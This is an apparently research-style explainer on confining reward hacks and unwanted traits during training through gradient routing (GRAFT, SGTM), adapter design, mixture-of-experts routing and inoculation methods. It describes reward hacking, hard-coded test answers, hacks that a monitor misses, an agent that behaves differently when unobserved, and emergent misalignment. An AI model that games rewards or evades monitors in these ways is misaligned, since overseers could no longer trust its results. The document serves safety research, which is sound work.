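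The shared solution prevailed reliably only when training included at least about 40 per cent of the possible combinations. With fewer, each matrix took part in too few paths for the shared solution to learn decisively faster. The threshold was similar when Saxe and colleagues built routing tasks from photographs and handwritten digits, with up to 10,000 combinations.

The starting weights must also be small. Networks with large random weights learned the training combinations just as well, but they did not develop a shared representation and failed on new combinations. Such a network already responds to the input in many different ways, so it can fit the data with small adjustments throughout, and no pathway has to grow from almost nothing. This seriously limits how far the theory applies to adapters, because they are added to a network that has already learned a great deal.

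### An always-active pathway can be the fastest

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2025) extended this analysis to ReLU networks that had to learn their own gates. Each input named an object and one of three contexts. The network had to output some of the object's properties in every context and others in only one. The trained network's behaviour matched that of a gated network with four pathways. One pathway was active on every input and learned the average answer. The other three were each active in two of the three contexts and learned to correct the common pathway's errors. The trained network contained no neurons dedicated to a single context, although a separate group for each context would have been a natural solution.

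Jarvis and colleagues proved that, on this task, a common pathway is the fastest-learning pathway the network can form. A pathway learns faster when its inputs correlate more strongly with its target outputs, and removing input features or output labels can only reduce the strongest correlation. Restricting the pathway to fewer examples also slows it down, but the proof of this step relies on all the common pathway's outputs being positive. Every example then pushes the pathway in a compatible direction, so leaving any out reduces the total push.

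The common pathway remained with four or five contexts or with a second hidden layer. In the deeper network, it formed after about 500 passes through the data, while the context-specific pathways formed only after about 12,000. Stopping training between those points would have produced a network with only the common behaviour.

### When sharing would favour the kept weights

Neither of these studies involved a reward hack, so what follows is an inference. If a hack raises the reward on most inputs, weights that are active on every input should learn it faster than a module that is active on only some of them. The proof about the common pathway also implies that this advantage should fail when the hack raises the reward on few inputs and lowers it on the rest. Gradients from the other inputs then push the always-active weights away from the hack, but they don't affect a module that is active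 only where the hack raises the reward.

The two-parameter network can represent both situations if a acts on every input, b acts on only some of them, and their learning rates are equal. If the output should be 1 everywhere, the only exact solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so the whole hack ends up in the kept weights. If the output should be 1 where b acts and 0 elsewhere, the only exact solution is a = 0 and b = 1.

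In the second situation, a still learns some of the hack at first. Both parameters start at zero, so the other inputs have no error to correct until a starts to grow. If the hack is rewarded on 10 per cent of inputs, a rises to 0.08 before training on the other inputs reduces it. If the hack is rewarded on 90 per cent, a rises to 0.44, then takes about seven times as long to fall to half that value as it took to reach it. A training run of ordinary length could easily end with much of the hack still in a.

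Opposing gradients penalise an unconditional hack in the kept weights, but they do not rule out a conditional one. Real always-active weights are more flexible than a single number, so they can learn a rule for when to hack. The other inputs then produce no gradient against that rule.

They may also be weak in reinforcement learning. In one of Ward and colleagues' small tasks, the model had to sort a list of numbers, but on some prompts it could earn extra reward by copying the list unsorted. In one version, the only sign that copying would not earn the extra reward was that the list began with its largest number. The model did not learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart and tried to copy the list on both. Under GRPO, training discourages a failed hack only if other attempts at the same prompt score better, and few do once nearly every attempt is a hack.

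The argument about sharing applies only when the components differ in how often they are active. Both of Ward and colleagues' adapters run on every input, so neither has this advantage. The argument matters more for designs like Ghosal and colleagues', in which each sink neuron is active on only some of the texts.

### Competition between branches in multimodal networks

Multimodal networks process two or more kinds of input, such as colour video and depth measurements, usually with a separate branch for each. They tend to rely on one branch and neglect the others. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed that the network relies on whichever input it learns from fastest and then does not learn from the others.

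Their networks had two branches, each making its own prediction, with connecting layers that passed information between them. To measure how much the network depended on an input, they blocked information from that input's branch and recorded how much less accurate the other branch became. On a hand-gesture task, blocking depth information reduced the colour branch's accuracy by 63 per cent of its original value, while blocking colour information reduced the depth branch's accuracy by 1 per cent.

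One measure of learning speed divides the squared size of the gradient for each group of parameters by the squared size of the parameters themselves, then adds up the results over all training steps. The ratio between two groups shows which has changed more for its size. Adding up over all steps avoids one weakness of comparing gradients at the end of training, when they may be near zero everywhere. Across dozens of training runs on each of three tasks, the imbalance in learning speed closely followed the imbalance in use.

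In the experiment most relevant to interchangeable components, Wu and colleagues gave both branches the same input, and many of the networks still relied mainly on one branch. Each branch was favoured about equally often, so the average imbalance over all runs was close to zero. The theory of parallel pathways predicts this pattern when two components differ only in their random starting weights. When the inputs differed, the imbalance was consistently towards the same input.

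They also tried a training algorithm that, whenever one branch got too far ahead, took several steps designed to speed up the other. One dataset paired a grey image of each digit with a coloured one, and the colour predicted the label in training but not in testing. Ordinary training reached 45 per cent accuracy on the test images and the new algorithm reached 91 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a network that saw only the grey images. The gains were much smaller on the other two tasks, at 1.3 percentage points for recognising three-dimensional objects and 0.4 for recognising hand gestures with a network trained from scratch.

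This is good evidence that learning speed affects which branch a network uses, but the set-up differs from two adapters that share one output. Wu and colleagues gave each branch a separate loss, so a correct answer from one branch did not automatically remove the error for the other. The neglected branch could reduce its loss by using information from the other branch, which it received through the connecting layers.

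They also found that a stronger L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of every weight, made the imbalance worse. The product example suggests why. Producing an output of 1 from a single product of two weights requires weights with a total absolute size of at least 2, whereas splitting it equally between two products requires at least 2.8. A penalty on squared weights, which pulled the simple a + b network towards an equal split, is the same for both of these arrangements. The effect of weight decay on which component learns a hack may therefore depend on how the components are built.

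Zhang, Latham and Saxe developed a theory of the same bias in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023). They calculated the length of the phase in training when the network uses only one input. This phase is longer when the branches join at a later layer, and its length also depends on the data and the starting weights. The network may never learn to use the second input if it adds no information beyond the first.

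A network may learn the less useful of two inputs first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives a small example in which learning the first input reduces the loss less than learning the second does later. By analogy, the component that learns a hack first might not be the one that could implement it best.

Early training can have lasting effects. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports experiments on pairs of similar images, such as the two views in a stereo photograph, chosen so that neither was more informative than the other. Disturbances early in training still affected how well the network later combined the two. The paper concludes that the fate of these networks is "sealed during the initial transient learning", and that results from wide, shallow networks do not carry over to deep ones.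 If early training has the same effect on adapters, an intervention to control where a hack forms would need to begin before the hack starts to form.

### Why two LoRA adapters tend to learn the same thing

One component can learn faster than another only if their updates differ. Two LoRA adapters attached to the same weight matrix receive very similar updates. Let G be the gradient that the full matrix would receive from an example. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives the gradients for an adapter's two matrices, A and B, from G. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. Since B starts at zero, A does not change in the first step.

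Two adapters on the same matrix receive the same gradient G on every example. After the first step, their corrections are proportional to G A₁ᵀA₁ and G A₂ᵀA₂, so they differ only because the random matrices A₁ and A₂ pick out different parts of the input. Averaged over random choices of A, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix, so both adapters have the same expected update. A higher rank brings each adapter's update closer to that average.

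Ward and colleagues consider a limiting case in which each adapter can be any matrix. In this case, an unmasked example of the hack changes both adapters by exactly the same amount, even if masking has already taught the hack to only one of them. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker form of this effect to build up in low-rank adapters, which would explain these adapters' poorer localisation.

The adapters they chose instead are small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each computes g(x) = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative values. The gate can therefore turn a hidden neuron off for some inputs and on for others. The gradient for W_down is the error signal at the output multiplied by the activity of the adapter's own hidden neurons. Both adapters receive the same error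 signal, but their neurons can respond differently to the same prompt.

If one adapter has neurons that are active when a hack is possible, an example of the hack changes that adapter more than the others. Its gate and input weights also learn faster where its output weights are already large, which is the multiplicative growth described earlier. A LoRA adapter also has intermediate values, Ax, and its two matrices are also multiplied together. But these values are a linear function of the input, so they cannot switch off on ordinary prompts the way a gated neuron can.

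An MLP design allows two adapters to separate without determining which one learns the hack. Ward and colleagues gave both adapters the same number of neurons and the same random initialisation scheme, so neither had a built-in advantage before masking.

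## What changes when a component is cut off from part of the gradient?

Ward and colleagues' two adapters start out evenly matched, so the developers use gradient routing to determine which one learns a hack. Gradient routing stops chosen examples from updating chosen parameters. Suppose that a monitor flags half of the hacks in the two-parameter network. The module b learns from every hack, while the always-active weight a learns only from the unflagged half. Then a moves half as fast as b, so the hack splits between them as it would if b had twice the learning rate. This assumes that flagged and unflagged hacks push the parameters in the same direction, which may not be true of hacks that work differently.

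### The original method

Cloud and colleagues define gradient routing as training in which every connection in the network can have a separate multiplier for each training example. The multiplier scales the error signal that the backward pass carries back along that connection, so setting every multiplier to 1 gives ordinary training. In practice, they mask only a few layers, mostly with zeros and ones. This takes one line of code, which replaces an activation h with m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h), where m is the multiplier and "stop" keeps the value of h but treats it as a constant when the program computes gradients. With m = 0, the network's output is unchanged, but no gradient passes back through h.

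Expand, route and ablate is a three-step procedure for removing content from a language model. It adds new neurons to some layers, trains the network from scratch, and then deletes the new neurons. During training, it lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected words in the texts whose content is to be removed. The rate is sometimes set below zero, which pushes the original neurons away from fitting those words. After the deletion, a very short round of training on other text repairs some of the damage.

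They also tested gradient routing in reinforcement learning. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid until it reaches one of two squares, DIAMOND and GHOST, or has taken 32 steps. The developers want it to go to DIAMOND, but they can check which square it reached only in some episodes. The agent's input shows which squares they can check, so the agent can learn to behave differently when they can't check.

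The agent's network contains two small subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes. When the developers can check the outcome, they update only the expert assigned to the square the agent reached and train the gate to favour that expert. When they cannot check, they train the whole network as usual. After training, they steer the agent by using the DIAMOND expert alone.

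When the developers could check 5 per cent of squares, the steered agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. One of those methods penalised the agent for reaching GHOST when the developers could see it, and rewarded it for reaching a special square in every other case. That agent learned to avoid GHOST under oversight and to head for a nearby GHOST otherwise. The result supports routing as an alternative to penalties, but it did not come from the mask alone, because the researchers also trained the gate to keep the two behaviours apart, and Ward and colleagues' adapters have no gate between them.

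### What each kind of mask lets through

Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients of activations, the values that neurons pass forward, while Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of parameters. A single hidden neuron with input weight u and output weight v illustrates why this difference matters. For an input x, the neuron's activation is h = ux, and it adds vh to the output. The gradient for u is the residual times v times x, and the gradient for v is the residual times h.

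A mask on h blocks the gradient for u, which has to travel back through h, but not the gradient for v, which lies between h and the output. The output weights of a neuron that the developers meant to protect therefore keep learning from labelled examples. The mask also blocks any error signal that earlier layers would have received through h, so even the parameters in those layers that are supposed to learn get an altered gradient.

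Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes every gradient normally and then sets those of the retain parameters to zero. Neither u nor v changes, and the forget parameters in earlier layers receive the same gradient they would have received without a mask. SGTM also covers all layers, whereas the original method masked only some, so the weights in the others could still learn from all the data.

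SGTM treats three kinds of training data differently:

| Training data | Forward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | Whole network | Learn | Do not learn |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Learn | Learn |
| Known to be clean | Forget parameters set to zero | Do not learn | Learn |

On labelled data, the retain parameters still help produce the output, so the forget parameters learn only what is missing from it. On clean data, SGTM switches the module off instead of masking gradients, which trains the rest of the network to work alone and gives the module no gradient. The method is weakest on unlabelled data, where any example of the unwanted subject can update the weights that the developers keep. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage and found it small in their tests.

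Most ordinary text is also unlabelled. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues treated only a quarter of the English text as known to be clean. In their Wikipedia experiment, they did so for only a tenth of the non-biology articles. The module therefore learned from a lot of text unrelated to its purpose.

The rule also has exceptions. In the bilingual experiment, the embeddings, which turn each word-piece into a list of numbers, learned from both languages because Spanish has many word-pieces that English lacks. In another variant, labelled examples could update the output weights of the attention and MLP layers. The resulting model performed better on other subjects, but it had lost less biology knowledge than a model trained with full masking that had the same level of general knowledge.

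Developers can also apply a mask only some of the time. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give a language model a small module for each sensitive subject. On text about that subject, the module always learns, and the rest of the network learns with a probability the developers choose. The mask is complete at a probability of 0 and absent at 1.

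They trained a model of 26 million parameters on children's stories with a probability of 0.3, so the kept weights learned from roughly three in ten batches on the topic. After switching off a module, they measured what remained as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. For stories about a deadline or time limit, this was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen those stories, so the kept weights were no better at the topic despite training on some of it. This is probably in part because the module was active in those batches and had already reduced the error left for the kept weights to learn from. The topic also overlaps heavily with other children's stories, as the 0.65 score shows, so only a limited amount could leak into the kept weights.

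Roland and colleagues give each group of parameters its own copy of the optimiser. Adam moves parameters along a running average of past gradients, so a parameter whose current gradient is zero can keep moving for some time. Separate optimisers let the developers skip one group's update altogether.

### How GRAFT assigns each attempt to an adapter

Ward and colleagues call their method GRAFT, for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning. It follows the same idea as SGTM, but the examples are now the model's own attempts, and a monitor supplies the labels. Each training step has seven parts:

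1. With both adapters on, the model makes a group of attempts at each prompt in the target environment, where hacking is possible.
2. With only the retain adapter on, it makes attempts in a second environment, called the anchor environment. For the eight-billion-parameter model this is a set of programming problems that do not allow the hacks.
3. The monitor sorts the target attempts into flagged and unflagged.
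4. The program computes each target attempt's advantage as in ordinary GRPO, except that the average reward it subtracts, called the baseline, covers only the unflagged attempts in the group.
5. The retain adapter's gradient counts unflagged and anchor attempts with weight 1 and flagged attempts with weight 0.
6. The forget adapter's gradient counts unflagged attempts with weight 1 and flagged attempts with weight 2. Anchor attempts add nothing, because this adapter was off.
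7. A modified version of Adam turns the two gradients into parameter updates.

The monitor doesn't change rewards, so a flagged hack that passes the test still counts as a success. The model learns to repeat it, but only through the forget adapter. The mask applies to an attempt's whole gradient, including the term that some experiments use to keep the model close to its original version.

In an example group of sixteen attempts at one prompt, six are hacks that the monitor flags, one is a hack that it misses, one is an honest solution, and eight fail. The eight successes, including the hacks, each get a reward of 1 and the failures get 0, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The baseline is 0.2 because two of the ten unflagged attempts succeed. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.6, and each failure has an advantage of −0.4. The last two columns show the number of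 attempts multiplied by the advantage and the weight.

| Attempts | Number | Ordinary GRPO advantage | GRAFT advantage | Total for retain adapter | Total for forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hacks | 6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Missed hack | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Honest solution | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Failures | 8 | −1 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −3.2 |

The mask keeps the six flagged hacks from updating the retain adapter, but the missed hack still updates it with the same weight as the honest solution. The missed hack's advantage is 1.6, compared with 1 under ordinary GRPO. The retain adapter will learn little from missed hacks only if they are rare or produce a small gradient for some other reason.

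### Why the baseline leaves out flagged attempts

Under ordinary GRPO, the sixteen advantages add up to zero. But flagged hacks usually have high rewards, so the advantages of the unflagged attempts alone have a negative sum, which is 2 × 1 − 8 × 1 = −6 in the example. Ward and colleagues found that training the retain adapter on attempts with a negative sum made the deployment configuration less stable. Computing the baseline from only the unflagged attempts makes the advantages of those attempts add up to zero again.

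A short calculation suggests a second benefit. Let P be the probability that the monitor does not flag an attempt, and let R be the average reward of unflagged attempts. For a plain policy-gradient step, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the retain adapter's average update from the target environment is

**gradient of (P × R) − baseline × gradient of P**

If the baseline equals R, this simplifies to P × gradient of R. The adapter then learns to make unflagged attempts more successful, and nothing pushes it to change how often the monitor flags an attempt. If the baseline is higher than R, as in the example, where the ordinary baseline is 0.5 and R is 0.2, a further term pushes P down. Flagged attempts then become more likely, so the retain adapter can learn flagged hacks without receiving a gradient from one.

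Ward and colleagues note that the baseline makes little difference to the behaviour the model learns on average. This fits the calculation if the adapters have equal influence. Because flagged attempts have weight 2 in the forget adapter, a higher baseline pushes that adapter towards unflagged attempts by as much as it pushes the retain adapter away from them. The two effects cancel in the whole network but still move some of the hack from one adapter to the other.

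If the monitor flags all but one attempt in a group, the new baseline is the remaining attempt's own reward, so that attempt's advantage is zero and neither adapter learns from it. If the monitor flags the whole group, GRAFT goes back to using the average of all the rewards.

### Why flagged attempts have double weight

In the two-parameter network, an ordinary update moves *a* and *b* by 0.01 each, which raises the output by 0.02. If a mask holds *a* fixed, the output rises by only 0.01. Doubling *b*'s gradient restores the increase to 0.02.

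Without this correction, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than missed ones. The monitor would then act as a weak penalty, and training would favour hacks the monitor misses, which Ward and colleagues set out to avoid. The correction is exact only when the two adapters influence the output equally. A forget adapter that has already specialised in hacking may affect hacks more than the retain adapter does, and doubling would then overcorrect.

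### Why Adam needs a different estimate of scale

Adam rescales each parameter's steps by the size of its gradients, so it would largely undo the weights of 0 and 2. Suppose all the hacks push a parameter in the same direction, with flagged hacks supplying 0.9 of its gradient and missed hacks 0.1. With no mask, the gradient is 1 in both adapters, and each adapter takes a step of size 1, in units of the learning rate.

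GRAFT's weights change the gradients to 0.1 in the retain adapter and 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.9 in the forget adapter. If Adam estimated the scale from these gradients, it would divide 0.1 by 0.1 and 1.9 by 1.9, and both adapters would again take steps of size 1. The retain adapter would then learn the hack from the missed tenth as fast as it would have with no mask.

Ward and colleagues' version takes the scale from the unmasked gradients, so the divisor is 1 for both adapters and the steps are 0.1 and 1.9. They add up to 2, as they did before masking. Real gradients vary from step to step, so ordinary Adam would cancel the weights less exactly than in this example.

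### Access that the network learns for itself

GRAFT and SGTM need labels to decide which parameters may learn from an example. Mixture-of-experts models, a design many large language models now use, make a similar choice without labels. *EMO* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a set of expert subnetworks replaces the feedforward part of each layer. For each token, or word-piece, a small router gives every routed expert a probability, and the layer runs only the few with the highest probabilities. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token.

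If the router does not select an expert for a token, neither the expert nor its router score gets any gradient from that token. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows this by deriving the gradients for one token at one layer. A selected expert's gradient is proportional to the weight the router gives it. Gradient descent raises a selected expert's router score if that expert reduces the loss more than the weighted average of the selected experts. An unselected expert might have reduced the loss more than any of them, but the gradient does not reflect this.

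In gradient routing, a component with a masked gradient still contributes to the output, whereas an unselected expert contributes nothing and so cannot reduce the residual error that the other components receive. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, which has one expert for the texts to be removed and another for everything else, and runs only one at a time. When some of the texts to be removed were unlabelled, deleting their expert did not remove what the model had learned from them.

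When the router often selects an expert early in training, that expert receives more training, becomes more useful, and so attracts more tokens. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains that models tend to use only a few experts unless developers intervene, usually by adding a loss term that encourages equal use.

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which every expert contributes in proportion to its routing probability. The gradient for an expert is then the residual times that probability, so an expert with a probability of 0.9 learns nine times as fast as one with a probability of 0.1. An expert with a low probability is also slow to recover, because the gradient for its router score shrinks with its probability. If there are two experts and the less-used one has a steady advantage, its recovery time is inversely proportional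 to its starting probability, so an expert that starts at 0.001 takes about ten times as long as one that starts at 0.01.

In their model the neglect is never permanent if the experts keep learning, but it can last longer than any practical training run. Xu and colleagues also point out that experts used equally overall can still be used unequally on particular inputs. All the prompts that allow a hack could go to the same expert while every expert handles the same number of tokens. Only that expert might then learn the hack, even without labels, but the developers would not have chosen which expert it was.

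*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that routing becomes fixed early in training, and somewhat more so when the training data repeat. If so, the experts that the router already favours for similar text will probably learn a hack that first appears during fine-tuning.

### What shared experts learn

Shared experts are the closest equivalent in these models to always-active weights. In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without them. Each layer had 66 experts, eight of which ran on each token. In the models with shared experts, two of those eight were shared. Switching off a shared expert damaged the model's predictions far more than switching off a routed one, and this was already true a fifth of the way through training.

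That comparison exaggerates the difference. A shared expert acts on every token, while a routed one acts on about 9 per cent of them on average, so removing the routed one would do less harm even if both were equally important whenever they ran. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, which replaced the learned router with random choices, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this did much less harm to the model with shared experts than to the model without them. It made little difference which routed experts ran in the first model, because the shared ones supplied most of the layer's output. The model with shared experts also specialised its routing more slowly. Its dependence on the learned router hardly increased between 20 and 50 per cent of the way through training.

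Other work is consistent with this. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) proves that, in a statistical model, shared experts need less data than routed ones to reach the same accuracy. According to *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025), the AI company DeepSeek found that its models lost much of their ability when it switched off the shared experts.

These results concern ordinary language modelling, so they suggest but do not directly show that a hack that works on many kinds of prompt would form largely in the shared experts, because those experts receive a gradient from every successful attempt. Deleting a routed expert would then remove little of the hack.

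Leaving out shared experts would not solve the problem, because experts replace only the feedforward part of each layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared experts, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and runs eight of its 128 routed experts on each token. All prompts still share its attention weights and embeddings, and an ordinary training run lets them learn from every hack.

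## What if one component already produces the misbehaviour?

Inoculation supplies the misbehaviour during training from a source that the developers later remove. It leaves the gradients unmasked, unlike gradient routing, which controls which weights may learn from an example. If the developers of the two-parameter network freeze b at 1 before a starts to learn, the output already matches the target. The residual is then zero, so a stays at zero and deleting b after training removes the whole hack.

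The value a learns depends on how strongly b already produces the hack. When b is frozen at 0.8, a learns the missing 0.2. When b is frozen at 2, a falls to −1, and the network does the opposite of the hack if b is removed.

### Debiasing ensembles

Researchers first used this idea against shortcuts in datasets. In one set of questions about images, "tennis" is the most common answer to training questions that start with "What sport", so a model can often be right without using the image. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a small model that received only the type of question, then froze it. They trained the main model in combination with the frozen one:

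**combined prediction = softmax(log p_main + log p_frozen)**

This multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. After training, they used the main model alone.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the frozen model gives the right one a probability of 0.95. An untrained main model gives each answer 0.5, so the combined prediction is still 0.95. The residual is 0.05, compared with 0.5 without the frozen model, so the main model's first update from this example is a tenth as large. On an example where the shortcut fails, the frozen model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.05, and the residual is 0.95. The main model therefore learns most from the examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

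If the shortcut works on 95 per cent of examples, the average push towards it is 0.95 × 0.05 and the average push away from it is 0.05 × 0.95. These cancel, so training gives the main model no net push towards the shortcut, however long it lasts.

If the hack earns the reward every time, however, no training example lowers its probability, so the frozen model only slows the learning. Suppose the main model is a single weight that raises the log-odds of the hack and learns by plain gradient descent with small steps. In the time it would take to reach a probability of 0.95 if trained alone, the main model's own probability of the hack reaches 0.67 when it is trained with the frozen model. After ten times as long, it reaches 0.92.

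This simple product of probabilities failed on an artificial dataset in which the first word usually indicated the label, but a marker showed when that word was random. The main model learned to cancel the frozen model's contribution whenever the marker appeared. When used alone on those examples, the main model gave the class indicated by the first word a probability of 22.5 per cent, below the one third expected from an uninformative word with three classes. This resembles the case in which b is too strong and a becomes negative.

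Clark and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the frozen model's log-probabilities by a learned number that depended on the input. The number fell to about zero on examples with the marker, and the main model then gave the indicated class a probability of 34.5 per cent, close to the correct third. But the main model can also learn the shortcut itself and switch the frozen model off. This sometimes happened, so they also tried a penalty to discourage switching it off. The best variant on each test improved accuracy by 12 percentage points on image questions whose usual answers had changed, and by 9 points on a reading test with distracting sentences.

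Building the frozen model requires knowing the shortcut in advance. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) avoids this by training a smaller and a larger model together. An extra loss on the smaller model encouraged the two models to rely on it for simple patterns, and a constraint discouraged them from learning the same information. When used alone, the larger model gained 10 points on a test of questions about images.

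They also tried training the smaller model first and freezing it, but the larger model then performed poorly, sometimes close to chance. The smaller model had probably learned much more than the shortcut, so the larger one also avoided valid ways of solving the task. An inoculation source therefore needs to contain the misbehaviour and little else.

### Prompts and steering vectors

A language model may already be able to produce the misbehaviour on request. In inoculation prompting, developers add such a request to the training prompts and leave it out after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on coding answers that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected value. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers with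 ordinary prompts. With two of the four prompts, a seven-billion-parameter model did better than before fine-tuning, although every training answer was a hack. It had probably learned from those answers to follow instructions and write valid code.

Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use a certain programming language, were much less effective. Across four experiments, prompts that produced more of the misbehaviour before training also tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method was sensitive to wording. In an experiment on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

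In preliminary experiments, the protection seemed to weaken with longer training. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt. The protection may also weaken because a small residual adds up over many steps, as in the calculation for a hack that always earns the reward.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. They also found that describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviours in those datasets.

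They propose that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour. To test this, they taught a model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against speaking Spanish. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of reward. The reward that training implicitly assigns to a response depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its target probability to its original probability. If the training data give a hack a target probability of 95 per cent and its original probability is 1 per cent, the logarithm is about 4.6. If a prompt raises the original probability to 50 per cent, the logarithm falls to about 0.6, which leaves less for the weights to learn.

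A prompt can also make the model behave worse than the training data. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project suggested that the method works this way. Training would then push the kept weights away from the misbehaviour, as when b is frozen at 2.

Suppressing a bad response does not teach a model a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained this way rarely corrected a user's false claim, which is unsurprising if the training data contain no corrections.

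Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, supplies the trait through the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Developers average the activity in responses that show the trait, subtract the average for responses that don't, and add the resulting vector at one layer throughout fine-tuning. They stop adding it when they deploy the model.

The suppression can be far from complete. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89 and 100 per cent. With the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy was still 28, 60 and 76 per cent in the three models, and hallucination was between 70 and 95 per cent.

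Steering against hallucination also strongly affected refusals. In one model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, while hallucination fell only to 77.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, and steering may have prevented much of that damage. Each result comes from a single run, but a vector extracted for one trait can evidently affect others.

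### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues supply the misbehaviour with a trained LoRA adapter, in three stages:

1. They train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the undesired trait.
2. They freeze it and train a new task adapter alongside it, on examples that show both a desired and an undesired trait.
3. They discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter alone.

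In most of the experiments, attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the loss at the start of the second stage. This supports the explanation that the inoculation adapter leaves less for the task adapter to learn.

The plain version applies the inoculation adapter at full strength to every input. The gated version learns where to weaken it. For an internal activity vector x, the adapter's contribution is

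**B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), with g(x) = σ(Wx + c)**

A and B are the adapter's frozen matrices. The function σ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, so each internal dimension of the adapter has its own gate. All the gates start at 0.5 and learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter. Like the learned number in the debiasing ensembles, the gates can reduce the source's contribution where it does not fit the data.

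The complementary-gated version also multiplies the task adapter's internal values by 1 − g(x). Where a gate is at 0.9, the corresponding part of the task adapter has a tenth of its normal effect on the output and receives a tenth of its normal gradient. This acts somewhat like a learned gradient mask, except that it also changes the forward pass. Both gated versions discard their gates after training, so the task adapter then runs at full strength.

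Riché and colleagues tested nine combinations of traits on models from five families:

| Model | Desired trait | Undesired trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Broad misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terminology | Broad misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | All capitals |
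| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Broad misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Broad misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, base model | All capitals | Sycophancy |

In the experiment with French and extreme-sports advice, the researchers trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 conversations from a general chat dataset, with the answers rewritten by another model to be egregiously misaligned. They then froze this adapter and trained the task adapter on dangerous extreme-sports recommendations translated into French. Finally, they removed the inoculation adapter and collected ten answers to each of 48 questions that test for broad misalignment. The plain and gated versions reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model spoke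 French about as often. The complementary-gated version performed about as well as prompting.

An adapter can also supply behaviour that no prompt elicits. In the cipher experiment, the task data was French text with each letter shifted along the alphabet by an amount that depended on the letter's position in the word. The model could not use this cipher when asked, so prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. With any of the three adapter versions, the model learned to answer in ordinary French and did not reliably learn the cipher, even though all the French in the task data was encoded.

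The base model did not yet follow instructions reliably, so an inoculation adapter trained on sycophantic answers would also have learned to follow instructions. Riché and colleagues therefore first trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions and kept it attached while they trained the inoculation adapter. This avoids the problem in the 2020 ensembles, where the frozen model had learned useful skills along with the shortcut.

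On average, stronger suppression of the undesired trait came with some loss of the desired one. The plain version suppressed the undesired trait strongly but kept less of the desired trait than prompting or preventative steering did. The gated version kept about as much of the desired trait as preventative steering and suppressed the undesired one more strongly. The complementary-gated version kept about as much of the desired trait as ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and suppressed the undesired one about as well as preventative steering.

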